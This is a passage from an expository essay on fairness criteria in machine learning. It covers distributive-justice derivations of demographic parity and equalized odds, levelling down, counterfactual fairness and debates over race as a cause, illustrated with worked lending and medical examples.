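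Their own example, in which the order within each group survives, concerns predicting who will get a PhD. In the fair world, religious people who speak one, two or three languages have chances of 1%, 3% and 3%, and other people have chances of 1%, 2% and 4%, so both groups have the same average chance. Prejudice in universities lowers religious people's chances to 0%, 1% and 2%. A single threshold of 2% now excludes religious people who speak two languages but accepts non-religious people who speak two languages, whose chance in the fair world is lower. Lowering the threshold to 1% for religious people corrects this completely.

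Bias often changes how a model ranks people within the same group. A hiring model that favours men may rank one man above another because the first man's CV is in the third person, and "he" reveals his sex, while the second man's CV uses "I". The bias in favour of men then harms the second man, and a separate threshold for women would not help him.

Favier and Calders argue that if bias preserves the order within each group, finding the best model only requires finding the right thresholds, so many elaborate fairness methods are superfluous. If bias changes that order, they argue, methods that rely on the five assumptions have the wrong objective. Experiments by Goethals, Calders and Martens found that a number of fairness methods rerank people within groups, often for no apparent reason. Favier and Calders infer that all five assumptions must be false where this happens. That inference is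 too strong, since a method may rerank people just because it fits the data poorly. It is safer to conclude that a developer whose method reranks people needs to explain why the new order is fairer than the old one.

Whether the lender's 12 extra approvals would work depends on the same question. They gave B the same rates as A only because most of the people next in line were repayers with mistaken records. Approving 12 refused applicants at random would again have added more defaulters than repayers. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* gives two cases that differ in the same way. If managers mark down everyone in a disadvantaged group by about the same amount, an employer can correct for this by lowering the threshold for that group. But if a disease often shows no symptoms in one group, equal treatment rates would require doctors to treat more of its members without evidence of which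 ones are ill.

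## Assumptions about who benefits and who has a claim

A lender that knew exactly why repayment rates differ would still need two premises to choose a criterion. One is how much good or harm a loan does to the person who gets it, and the other is who has a moral claim to that benefit, for instance because of need or merit. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, show that the familiar criteria follow from particular versions of these premises.

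### The four-part framework

Their framework breaks a judgment of group fairness into four choices:

- the utility of a decision to its subject, meaning how much it benefits or harms that person
- the groups to compare
- the claim differentiator, the feature that determines which people have equal moral claims to utility
- the pattern of justice, the rule for how utility should be distributed across the groups

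When the decision and the outcome are both yes or no, there are four possible results, and each has a value w for the person concerned. The first digit after w stands for the decision and the second for the outcome, so w₁₀ is the value of a loan to someone who defaults. A person's utility is

u = w₁₁ × D × Y + w₁₀ × D × (1 − Y) + w₀₁ × (1 − D) × Y + w₀₀ × (1 − D) × (1 − Y)

For any one person, three of the four terms are zero. If J is the claim differentiator and the pattern of justice is equality, people with the same J must have the same average utility in every group:

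E[u | J = j, G = a] = E[u | J = j, G = b]

Baumann and colleagues compare only socially salient groups, such as those defined by race or gender, and expect group membership to have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. The two rooms in Hedden's lending case don't qualify, because the lender assigned applicants to them at random. A defender of equal error rates can therefore accept that a gap between the rooms is harmless and still object to a gap between races, but must then explain why a causal link between race and the outcome makes the gap unfair.

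### From moral premises to criteria

To derive demographic parity, assume that everyone has the same claim, so that J drops out. Assume also that a favourable decision has the same value whatever the outcome. Then w₁₁ and w₁₀ are equal and can both be written w₁, and w₀₁ and w₀₀ can both be written w₀. The formula shrinks to

u = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × D

The average in group a is w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × P(D = 1 | G = a). Setting this equal to the average in group b, subtracting w₀ from both sides and dividing by w₁ − w₀ leaves

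P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

The exact values of w₁ and w₀ don't matter, provided that they differ and neither depends on the group. If J is instead a feature the lender considers legitimate, such as income, the same steps lead to the requirement that approval rates be equal across groups among applicants with the same income.

For equal opportunity, the premise is that only people with Y = 1 have a claim. Among them, the formula becomes

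u = w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × D

The averages are now equal only if P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b). The value of a loan to a defaulter, w₁₀, no longer appears, so whether the criterion is met doesn't depend on how much defaulting hurts people.

Predictive parity makes the claim depend on the decision. Among people with D = 1,

u = w₁₀ + (w₁₁ − w₁₀) × Y

and equal averages require P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) to match P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b).

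| Criterion | Settings | Moral premise for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | No J; w₁₁ = w₁₀ and w₀₁ = w₀₀ | All applicants have the same claim, and a loan is worth as much to a defaulter as to a repayer |
| Equal opportunity | J = Y, counting only Y = 1; w₁₁ ≠ w₀₁ | Only people who would repay have a claim that matters, and a loan is worth the same to each of them |
| Equalized odds | J = Y, counting both values; w₁₁ ≠ w₀₁ and w₁₀ ≠ w₀₀ | Repayers have equal claims to one another, and so do defaulters |
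| Predictive parity | J = D, counting only D = 1; w₁₁ ≠ w₁₀ | Approved applicants have equal claims to do well out of their loans, and refused applicants don't count |

All four rows also depend on the assumptions that equality is the right pattern and that the values are the same for every group. Many of these premises are easy to dispute. Baumann and colleagues ask whether a bank that uses equal opportunity for men and women can ignore what happens to borrowers who default. The premise behind predictive parity is even stranger, because the lender decides who has a claim by deciding whom to approve.

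The derivations show that these premises are enough to support each criterion. Baumann and colleagues sometimes suggest that everyone who uses a criterion holds its premises, but the derivations don't establish that. An auditor might check true positive rates only for signs that something has gone wrong, without any view about what defaulters are owed. The framework is most useful when someone claims that fairness requires a particular criterion, because that claim depends on these premises or some replacement for them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* keeps the four components and recommends them for assessing fairness claims in audits.

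### Readings as equality of opportunity

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) look to theories of equality of opportunity for a reason why someone who would repay a loan would have a claim to one. This ideal is much broader than the criterion called equal opportunity. Economists who formalize it divide what shapes a person's life into circumstances, for which the person is not accountable, and "effort", which covers everything that can justify inequality, including, on some views, natural talent. The ideal requires that people who have made the same effort have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances.

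This ideal has several versions. A libertarian version lets a company use any algorithm and any data it legitimately holds, including data on race. A formal version, often called "careers open to talents", requires the company to judge applicants only on relevant qualifications. Heidari and colleagues equate this with leaving out the sensitive attribute. Substantive versions also require fair access to those qualifications, and Heidari and colleagues connect two of these versions to the statistical criteria.

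They illustrate the difference with four job applicants whose effort is measured by years of education. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Under the version based on Rawls, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects because they made the same effort. The luck egalitarian version, which follows Roemer, measures effort by a person's rank within their own group, because the group's overall level of education is a circumstance. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so they should have the same prospects, and Bob may get a worse job than Alice.

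To apply this to a prediction model, Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as the benefit they actually receive minus the benefit their effort entitles them to. A fair model gives people with the same entitlement the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever group they belong to. In lending, suppose entitlement Y is 1 for people who repay and 0 for people who default, and the actual benefit D is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Advantage is then D − Y, so a repayer has 0 if approved and −1 if refused, while a defaulter has 1 if approved and 0 if refused. The model is therefore fair if true and false positive rates are equal across groups, which is equalized odds. If everyone has the same entitlement, the fairness criterion becomes demographic parity.

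The method also shows a weakness in requiring equal accuracy for every group. That criterion treats the size of an error as the benefit, so it does not distinguish an employee who is paid more than they deserve from one who is paid less.

Predictive parity needs the reverse assumption, that the prediction measures what people are accountable for and the outcome is the benefit. For example, the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take because luck largely decides which few of them cause an accident. Heidari and colleagues also describe an online course that predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass an oral exam. A student who fails must wait a year to retake it, so a prediction of "pass" should be equally reliable for every group. Students are plausibly responsible for how they have studied, and the prediction has no value apart from the exam result.

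Heidari and colleagues present predictive parity as the luck egalitarian version of equality of opportunity, arguing that a yes-or-no prediction creates only two ranks. Predictive parity matches that version only loosely when approval rates differ. In the loan example, the model approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B, so it approves an applicant in the middle of A's ranking and refuses one in the middle of B's. By Roemer's measure, these two applicants made equal effort, but predictive parity doesn't compare them.

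On this account, the impossibility results reflect a moral conflict. If two applicants would both repay but the model predicts repayment for only one, they count as equally deserving under equalized odds but not under predictive parity. This is a good reason not to demand both criteria, though the theorems are arithmetic and hold regardless of what anyone deserves.

### What a loan is worth to the borrower

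Suppose a repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower, a default −2 because of the debt and the damaged credit record, and a refusal 0. In group A, the model would approve 48 repayers and 8 defaulters, for a total benefit of 48 − 16 = 32, or 0.32 per applicant. In group B, it would approve 32 repayers and 12 defaulters, for a total benefit of 32 − 24 = 8, or 0.08 per applicant.

The model satisfies equalized odds, so repayers get an average of 0.8 in both groups and defaulters get −0.4. The gap between 0.32 and 0.08 exists only because A has a larger share of repayers. Someone who thinks claims depend on repayment has no reason to object to the gap, but someone who thinks all applicants have an equal claim to benefit does, and might turn to demographic parity as the remedy.

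Raising B's approvals from 44 to 56 would equalize the groups' approval rates and so achieve demographic parity. If the 12 extra borrowers are 4 repayers and 8 defaulters, B's total becomes 36 − 40 = −4, an average of −0.04, so the applicants in B would on average be worse off than if the lender had refused them all. The lender could instead achieve parity by refusing 12 of the approved applicants in A at random, which would lower A's average to about 0.25 without changing B's.

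| | Average benefit in A | Average benefit in B |
|---|---|---|
| Present decisions | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 12 more approvals in B | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| 12 fewer approvals in A | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Only a random quarter of A's present approvals | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A model that approves 95% of repayers and 5% of defaulters | 0.53 | 0.32 |

If a default harms a borrower twice as much as repayment helps, a loan benefits the borrower on average only when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. B's approved applicants repay 72.7% of the time and so gain on average, but only a third of the 12 extra borrowers would repay. The lender needs a higher repayment chance, above 86%, if a default costs it six times what a repaid loan earns. Loans between the two thresholds help borrowers on average but lose the lender money, and B's approved applicants, taken together, fall in that range.

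The case against demographic parity here depends on counting a default as −2. The extra loans add 4 to B's total and subtract 8 times the harm of a default, so they would help B if a default did less than half as much harm as a repaid loan does good. That could be true of a small loan that the lender writes off without pursuing the borrower.

The values may also differ between groups. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* points out that a loan may be worth more to people with less money, just as a job interview is worth more to someone unemployed. If a repaid loan were worth 1.75 to members of B, their total would be 56 − 24 = 32, and the two groups would benefit equally without the lender changing its decisions. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that such values are hard to determine and offer no general method. A lender could at least ask former borrowers, including those who defaulted,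 whether they wish it had turned them down.

### Equality, priority and levelling down

Equality is only one possible pattern of justice. Baumann and colleagues describe three others:

- Maximin chooses the decision rule under which the worst-off group has the highest average utility. It allows inequality that benefits that group, an idea Rawls defended.
- Prioritarianism, or priority to the worse off, adds up the groups' utilities but gives more weight to the worst-off group. It maximizes k × (utility of the worst-off group) + (utility of the better-off group), with k greater than 1.
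- Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach some minimum t, and permits any inequality above it.

These patterns rank the options in the table differently. Strict equality ranks the fourth option highest, though the lender would turn away three-quarters of the people it now approves in group A, leaving A worse off and B no better off. It even ranks this option above the more accurate model, under which both groups would do far better. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism.

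Maximin rules out the extra approvals in B, which reduce the worst-off group's average to −0.04. Among the first four options, it ranks the present decisions and the two that cut approvals in A equally, since the lowest average is 0.08 in each. Priority to the worse off ranks the present decisions above both cuts, because it still gives some weight to A's benefit. A minimum of 0.1 would rule out every option except the better model.

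Most egalitarians value other things besides equality. They could say that the fourth option is better in one respect but worse overall, so the objection does not refute them. It does apply to a developer whose only fairness requirement for a model is equality between groups.

Baumann and colleagues give a medical example in which demographic parity, here equal treatment rates, can harm both groups. A new drug cures cancer but gives some patients severe side effects, which are more common in a minority group. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, a patient treated without side effects loses none, and a patient treated with side effects loses 0.8. Treatment is therefore worthwhile for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital already treats everyone above that level. To equalize treatment rates, it would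 have to treat minority patients whom the drug would harm on average, refuse majority patients whom it would help on average, or both. This harm depends on the hospital's threshold. If high costs led the hospital to treat only patients above 70%, treating more minority patients would benefit them on average until the threshold for their group fell below 50%.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) report in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down also happens in ordinary practice. They ran the standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, with small changes to Fairlearn's. When Fairlearn enforced demographic parity or equal opportunity on census data, the rate being equalised rose for women and fell for men. IBM's toolkit had a similar effect on German credit data. Developers often miss such losses because they report only the gap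 between groups, not each group's rate.

Equal opportunity requires groups to have equal true positive rates but doesn't set the rate, so a developer normally picks the most accurate model that satisfies it. Closing a gap loses the least accuracy when the developer changes the model's least confident decisions in both groups, raising the lower rate and lowering the higher one. Closing it only by raising the lower rate would mean overriding more confident predictions and losing more accuracy.

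Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the harm with cancer screening. Suppose a system detects 90% of future lung cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients. Flagging more Black patients as high risk might raise their rate to 80%, but would also lead to some unnecessary scans. If raising it further would cause too many false alarms, a developer can still equalize the rates by lowering the rate for white patients to 80%. The system would then miss ten more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, without helping any Black patients.

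"The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning" calls the habit of valuing only equality "strict egalitarianism by default". It proposes minimum rate constraints instead, such as a rule that a system must detect at least 80% of cancers in every group. This is a form of sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough. Such a constraint removes the reason for levelling down, which here would mean making the system worse for white patients so that groups are equal. The paper argues that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice, partly because researchers don't collect the evidence that a justification would need.

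The objection is weaker where one person's loss is another's gain. If an employer can hold only 20 interviews, an interview that a man loses can go to a woman, so equalizing the interview rates doesn't reduce the number of interviews. Who bears the cost matters too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes simulations of online advertising in which one group is more expensive to reach. Enforcing fairness often left no group better off, but making the platform bear the cost instead of its users prevented this.

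### When a criterion becomes a target

A developer can have good moral reasons for a criterion and still get a bad result by training a model to meet it. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* supports this with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A criterion is justified in a given setting if a model that distributed benefits fairly would meet it.
2. Other models would meet it too, and some of them distribute benefits unfairly.
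3. Training selects whichever of these models is most accurate on the recorded data, and the reasons for choosing the criterion play no part in the selection.
4. So the trained model may meet the criterion without the fair distribution that justified it.

The paper tests the argument on Hardt and colleagues' method for achieving equalized odds. The method takes a trained model and sets a different decision threshold for each group, adding randomness where thresholds alone are not enough.

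In the hiring case, an employer predicts applicants' future appraisal scores and interviews those ranked highest. Every applicant would benefit from an interview. Demographic parity may be justified if managers have marked one group down or if its members went to worse schools. If the bias affected everyone in the group about equally, separate thresholds for each group can work well, because the number of interviews is fixed and the benefit of an interview does not depend on the applicant's later score.

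In the lending case, a loan helps people who repay it and harms those who don't. Suppose unfair circumstances have made women more likely to default, so that among people who would have repaid, an accurate model wrongly refuses a larger share of women than of men. Equalized odds then requires a lower threshold for women. This could be justified if a wrongful refusal harms women more, perhaps because other lenders also treat them unfairly. But that justification implies a particular threshold. If a bad loan does twice as much harm as wrongly refusing a man, men should get a loan when their chance of repaying is above 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. If wrongly refusing a woman is one and a half times as bad as wrongly refusing a man, the threshold for women should be 2 / (2 + 1.5), or 57%. Equalized odds sets the thresholds where the error rates are equal, which would give 57% for women only by chance.

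In the disease case, which is the most serious, a model decides who gets a preventive treatment with severe side effects, and it is less accurate for one group because the available health data are less informative about that group. Suppose it identifies 90% of the people in group A who will get the disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who won't, while the figures for group B are 70% and 20%. Changing the threshold can't make the model more informative about B, but the method can still equalize the rates by making decisions in A partly at random. Treating a random 76% of those flagged in A and a random 14% of those not flagged brings A's rates to about 70% and 20%. B gains nothing from this, while a fifth of the people in A who will get the disease lose their treatment and more healthy people suffer side effects.

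Equalized odds may have been a reasonable way to detect the problem here, since the gap showed that the model served B badly. It became harmful when the developer used it to choose the remedy. Better data on B would solve the problem, if the developer can get it.

A defender of fairness constraints can reply that dropping them doesn't escape the problem. A model trained only for accuracy also optimizes a measure, agreement with the records, and a model trained for profit may do even less for the people it is used to judge. The objection to fairness constraints therefore applies to relying on any single target, not specifically to fairness criteria.

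A second reply is to set the thresholds by hand, based on the harms or bias that justified the criterion. This is acceptable in some cases, according to the paper, but it requires the developer to know how the bias arose and how large it is.

A minimum rate constraint would avoid the damage to group A in the disease case, but a developer can game this constraint too, by treating everybody. That identifies 100% of future patients in both groups but exposes all the healthy people to the side effects. The minimum therefore also needs a limit on false positives, and a strict enough pair of limits may be impossible to meet for group B.

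The most ambitious reply is to optimize the benefit to decision subjects directly. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) use the utility formula of Baumann and colleagues to look for decision rules under which neither the decision maker's utility nor a fairness score can improve without a loss to the other. The fairness score can be based on any of the four patterns of justice. Wilms and Heitz prove that, however the developer builds the model, these rules always apply a threshold to each person's chance of a good outcome, and that the threshold depends on the person's group.

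Some of these threshold rules accept people below the threshold and refuse those above it. Suppose a lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 0.5 from a default, while the borrower gains 1 by repaying and loses 1 by defaulting. Three applicants in the better-off group have repayment chances of 90%, 60% and 40%. Their expected benefits from a loan are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.2, and the lender's expected profits are 0.85, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other group's average benefit is zero and the lender must match it, the lender could refuse all three applicants and earn nothing. It does better to refuse only the safest applicant, because the other two applicants' expected benefits cancel out and their loans bring in an expected profit of 0.5.

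The lender equalizes average benefit by refusing the person with the most to gain and lending to someone it expects the loan to harm. In Wilms and Heitz's simulation with these values, most of the best trade-offs used such a rule for one of the two groups. Aiming for equality can therefore still lead to levelling down, even when benefit is measured correctly. This choice would not improve a fairness score based on the worst-off group's average benefit, because refusing the safest applicant in one group does nothing for the other.

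The method of Wilms and Heitz handles only one fairness score at a time, so it can't enforce equalized odds, which requires two. It also assigns the same values to everyone in a group who has the same decision and outcome, even if a refusal harms some of them far more than others.

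## What discrimination means and what the criteria leave out

People who call a system unfair often mean that it discriminates. In one sense every lending model does, because lenders use it to tell applicants apart. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses "discrimination" only for treatment that systematically puts one social group at a disadvantage relative to others. If only one employer turns away left-handed applicants, the policy is arbitrary but not discriminatory in this sense. If schools, banks and landlords turned them away too, handedness would determine people's place in society and would deserve the kind of concern we now have about race and sex.

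Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, and their disagreement affects which criterion, if any, could detect it.

### Four accounts of the wrong

One account of discrimination is that it ignores relevant merit. Race and sex are poor guides to how well someone will do a job, so an employer who relies on them makes mistakes, and the same groups keep suffering from them. Individual fairness, which requires treating similar applicants alike, comes closest to this account, but the employer decides which applicants count as similar. An employer who wants cheap staff can measure similarity by willingness to accept low pay and meet the criterion without considering who would do the job well. Another employer may want staff who won't take leave. If two applicants have the same training and record but one plans to have children, this employer can count them as very different and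 reject her without violating the criterion, although she has done everything an applicant could do to earn the job.

Calibration doesn't prevent this either. Suppose the lender in the loan example scores group A's applicants individually but gives everyone in B a score of 0.4, the share of B that repays. The scores can be calibrated in both groups. If the lender approves only people with scores above 0.5, it refuses all 40 of B's repayers based only on their group.

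On another account, discrimination is wrong because it demeans people by treating their group as inferior, which can happen even if the decision maker has no prejudiced beliefs. Fairness through unawareness may come closest to capturing this wrong, because it rules out one insulting basis for a decision, but it doesn't cover how people are treated during the process. Suppose the lender keeps all its decisions the same but requires only applicants from B to come to a branch and swear that they have told the truth. Approvals and error rates don't change, so every criterion that held before still holds.

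Narayanan argues that some automated hiring tools demean everyone who has to use them. Applicants answer preset questions on video, which a program then assesses, or play a game in which they pop virtual balloons. Employers use these tools mainly to fill low-paid jobs, such as retail and call center work, and rarely to hire the software engineers who build them. An audit that compares one employer's applicants with one another can't detect this difference between occupations.

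A third account is that discrimination deepens the disadvantage of a group that has already suffered injustice. Demographic parity comes closest to matching this account, since it spreads benefits evenly across groups whatever the history behind people's records. *Relative notions of fairness* also connects the account to error rates, though it calls equal error rates the hardest criterion to derive from any moral principle. Wrongful detentions are a rough measure of the burden a system places on a group, including the families and neighbours of those detained. Wrongful releases matter less to this comparison because the danger to the public depends mostly on the total number of them, not on which group the released people belong to.

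Either criterion can hold while the disadvantage grows. In the loan example, approving 12 more people in B achieved demographic parity but could leave B worse off on average. Similarly, a company could show payday loan advertisements to rich and poor people at the same rate, and some of the poor would end up in debt while most of the rich would ignore the advertisements.

The last account is that discrimination denies people equal standing in society. No criterion measures this well, because standing depends on many decisions by many institutions, and each criterion covers one system. Demographic parity prevents a single employer from favouring one group among its applicants. But if 95 men and 5 women apply to an engineering firm and it hires 20% of each, or 19 men and 1 woman, it satisfies demographic parity. Every firm in the country could satisfy it while engineering remained a male occupation,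 because girls learn early that it isn't for them. The other group criteria are also unaffected by how many people in each group apply. If a random half of B's applicants gave up on the lender, B would get 22 loans instead of 44, and every rate in the audit would stay the same.

None of these accounts covers every case. Neither does the popular idea that discrimination is wrong because people can't change their race or sex, since a bank that refuses Catholics discriminates even though people can change their religion. Yet much fairness research treats a sensitive attribute as a fixed fact about a person, separate from everything else on record. This assumption matters most for criteria that involve imagining the same person in a different group.

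### Counterfactual fairness

A natural way to test for discrimination is to ask whether the same applicant would have got the loan if she had been a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this question into a criterion. It requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each recorded feature depends on other features and on unrecorded background factors, U. Let D(G←b) be the decision a person would get if their group were b and their background factors stayed the same. A system is counterfactually fair if

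P(D(G←a) = d | X = x, G = a) = P(D(G←b) = d | X = x, G = a)

for every decision d, every record x and any groups a and b. Both sides concern the same people, those in group a with record x. To calculate the right-hand side, a developer infers their background factors from their records, changes their group in the equations, and works out what the rest of their records and the decision would then have been.

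In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do but drive no more aggressively. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to this group. A car insurer that considers only the liking for red will charge more to a member who scores 5 than to a non-member who scores 3, although both have an aggression of 3. If the insurer also knows each driver's race, it can subtract the 2 and charge them the same, so the premiums are fair only if the insurer uses race.

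The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only features that group membership doesn't affect, but there may be none. Kusner and colleagues tested their method by predicting first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 American law students. They believed that race and sex influenced both college grades and entrance exam scores, so they couldn't use those grades or scores directly. One of their models instead used them to infer an unrecorded quality, "knowledge". Its typical prediction error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex.

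The loss of accuracy is small, but the method needs strong assumptions. The model assumes that knowledge is independent of race and sex, which is a version of "we're all equal". Infinitely many other sets of equations would fit the data, and even experiments on every variable could not show which set is right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and regard such models as provisional.

They also suggest that the criterion avoids the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity. If prejudiced employers make members of B more likely to default, even a perfect prediction of default is counterfactually unfair. The lender should instead predict something like default with the influence of group membership removed. This quantity has the same base rate in both groups, so the impossibility results don't apply. But, as with incomes adjusted for the gender pay gap, the lender still needs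 a reason to think that loans based on this prediction will help the borrowers.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that applying the definition requires choosing which imaginary worlds to compare with the real one. For example, a woman's loan application may show a five-year career break to raise children. If the developer changes only her recorded sex, a model that ignores sex will give the same answer. If the developer also assumes that she would probably not have taken the break as a man, the same model may approve the loan.

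### Whether sex and race are separable attributes

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that causal models misrepresent what sex and race are. It discusses graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when 44% of male applicants were admitted but only 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The computer scientist Judea Pearl models sex as having an indirect effect on admission, through the choice of department, and a direct effect, which amounts to intentional discrimination.

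Separating these effects requires modularity, the assumption that one can change one part of a causal model while everything else works as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann first show how this can fail for religion. Suppose a model treats attending Sunday Mass as an effect of being Catholic. Modularity implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue and Catholicism would otherwise stay the same. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. The relation is constitutive rather than causal, like the relation between a water molecule and the two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom that make it up.

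They say the same about sex. That mathematics is "a male-y thing" is part of what being a man or a woman currently means, so a model that changes who studies mathematics while keeping "sex" as it was has changed what sex means without acknowledging it. They support this with an example about earlobes:

1. Rejecting applicants because their earlobes are attached to the side of the head is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't wrong in the special way that sex discrimination is.
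2. The difference is that sex affects what people expect of one another, what they study and how others treat them, while earlobes affect none of this.
3. So these social patterns are part of what makes sex discrimination wrong.
4. A "direct effect of sex" that treats sex as a bare physical trait therefore leaves out what makes it discrimination.

This objection is convincing against defining discrimination as a direct effect, but less so against using such an effect as evidence of discrimination. Social patterns may explain why sex discrimination matters, but a researcher can still detect it in an admissions office by changing the sex on an application form. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can change one person's details in this way, but deny that doing so isolates the effect of sex as a social category. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About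 Detecting Racial Discrimination*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) had already rejected the counterfactual model of discrimination in both law and social science.

### A defence of causal tests

Rejecting causal tests altogether would mean giving up some persuasive evidence. In a 2004 audit study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. It is hard to say what the study found if race can't be a cause.

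Some defenders say the cause is something closely related to race, not race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that most researchers in causal inference now study the effect of perceived race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, treats names and similar details as signals of race that a researcher can change, and argues that tests that change these signals are compatible with the view that race is a social construct. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, doubt that either approach is enough. Perceptions of race are closely tied to perceptions of names and schools. If every such detail is only a signal, then race itself consists of little more than appearance and ancestry, the view the critics reject.

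Their own defence accepts that names, schooling and social position may be part of race, but puts them in a separate model. Imagine a bird that pecks at anything red. We can explain a peck by saying the object was crimson or that it was red. An object can't change from red to blue and stay crimson, so red and crimson can't be separately adjustable parts of one model. But one model can describe shades and another can describe colours, with a rule linking them. The models agree if repainting a crimson object cyan in the first has the same effect as changing red to blue in the second. Like redness, race can be a cause that summarises more detailed facts.

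An audit study then tests the effect of race by changing one of those facts, if two assumptions hold. The first is that different ways of changing a person's apparent race have roughly the same effect. Suppose changing "Greg" to "Jamal" leads to 5 fewer callbacks per 100 applications, while changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, leads to 15 fewer. Someone then has to choose how much weight to give each change, and the effect of race depends on that choice.

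The second assumption is that the study compares the right people. Suppose an audit sends a man and a woman to the same interviews, both wearing skirts and giving the same answers. The audit keeps clothing constant, but it compares a woman who follows convention with a man who breaks it. This may be the right comparison for some purposes, but only a moral argument could show that it is. A similar choice divided the US Supreme Court in *Bostock*, in which an employer had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women.

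Mossé and colleagues also distinguish two causal questions about discrimination: whether a person would have fared better if her race or sex had been different, and whether she would have fared better if society had attached different norms to it. The woman with the career break might get her loan if she were a man, and she might also get it as a woman in a society that expected fathers to stay home as often as mothers. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to ask how changing a group's social meaning would matter, which is close to the second question. On this view, their proposal is itself a causal account.

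This defence shows that race can be a cause even if it is socially constructed. It helps audit studies more than it helps counterfactual fairness. An auditor can send out two résumés and count the replies, but Kusner's method requires equations for how an applicant's whole record would have turned out in another group, and nobody can test those equations by experiment.

### Categories and overlapping groups

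Even an auditor who only compares approval rates has to decide who belongs to each group. In 2020 Alex Hanna, Emily Denton and colleagues argued in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that researchers too often treat race as a fixed attribute, although institutions such as the census created the categories and have revised them. Race also has several dimensions that can differ for the same person, including how people identify themselves, which box they tick on a form and how others see them.

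Suppose 100 applicants identify themselves as members of B on their application forms, but a loan officer sees 20 of them as members of A. The officer approves 60% of the people he sees as A and 40% of those he sees as B. He therefore approves 44% of B's applicants (12 of the 20 and 32 of the 80), and an audit based on the forms finds a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap between the people he sees as A and those he sees as B is 20 points. How the officer sees people is the relevant measure for a study of prejudice, but ancestry may be better for a study of how past exclusion affects families today.

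People also belong to several groups at once. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in a 1989 article that discussed a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The company had hired white women and Black men, but not Black women. The court would not let the plaintiffs combine race and sex into a single claim, so it didn't recognize harm specific to Black women.

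A fairness criterion can miss the same thing. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four groups:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| White applicants approved | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| All applicants approved | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can satisfy demographic parity for race and for sex while approving Black women a third less often than Black men or white women. Ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,024 combinations, most of which would contain too few applicants for a reliable comparison, so somebody has to decide which combinations matter. *Relative notions of fairness* suggests paying most attention to divisions along which society has long been stratified, which requires a judgment about history that can't come from the lender's data.

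### The formalism trap

Even with better categories, a fairness criterion would still be a mathematical definition of a social idea. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2019 paper by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four colleagues, including Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, describes several traps to avoid. One is the formalism trap, the mistake of thinking that mathematics can capture the full meaning of fairness. They give three reasons why it can't.

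Fairness is partly procedural. If one manager fires an employee for being late and another fires an employee for being Black, the outcome is the same, but the second firing is discriminatory because of the reason for it. Fairness is also contextual, since a gap between groups that would be alarming in sentencing may be harmless in film recommendations. Finally, fairness is contestable, because people change what counts as discrimination by arguing about it in courts, legislatures and public life. A developer who writes one definition into a system can cut that argument short.

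The point about procedure is especially hard to answer with better statistics. Two lenders could make identical decisions, but one explains each refusal and corrects its mistakes on appeal, while the other only sends a form letter. They would score the same on every group criterion. Narayanan mentions a system used in the Netherlands in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud, which caused a scandal that brought down the government. It was one of many such systems that relied on flawed data and gave people no chance to appeal, and equalizing the rate of false accusations across groups would not have given them that chance.

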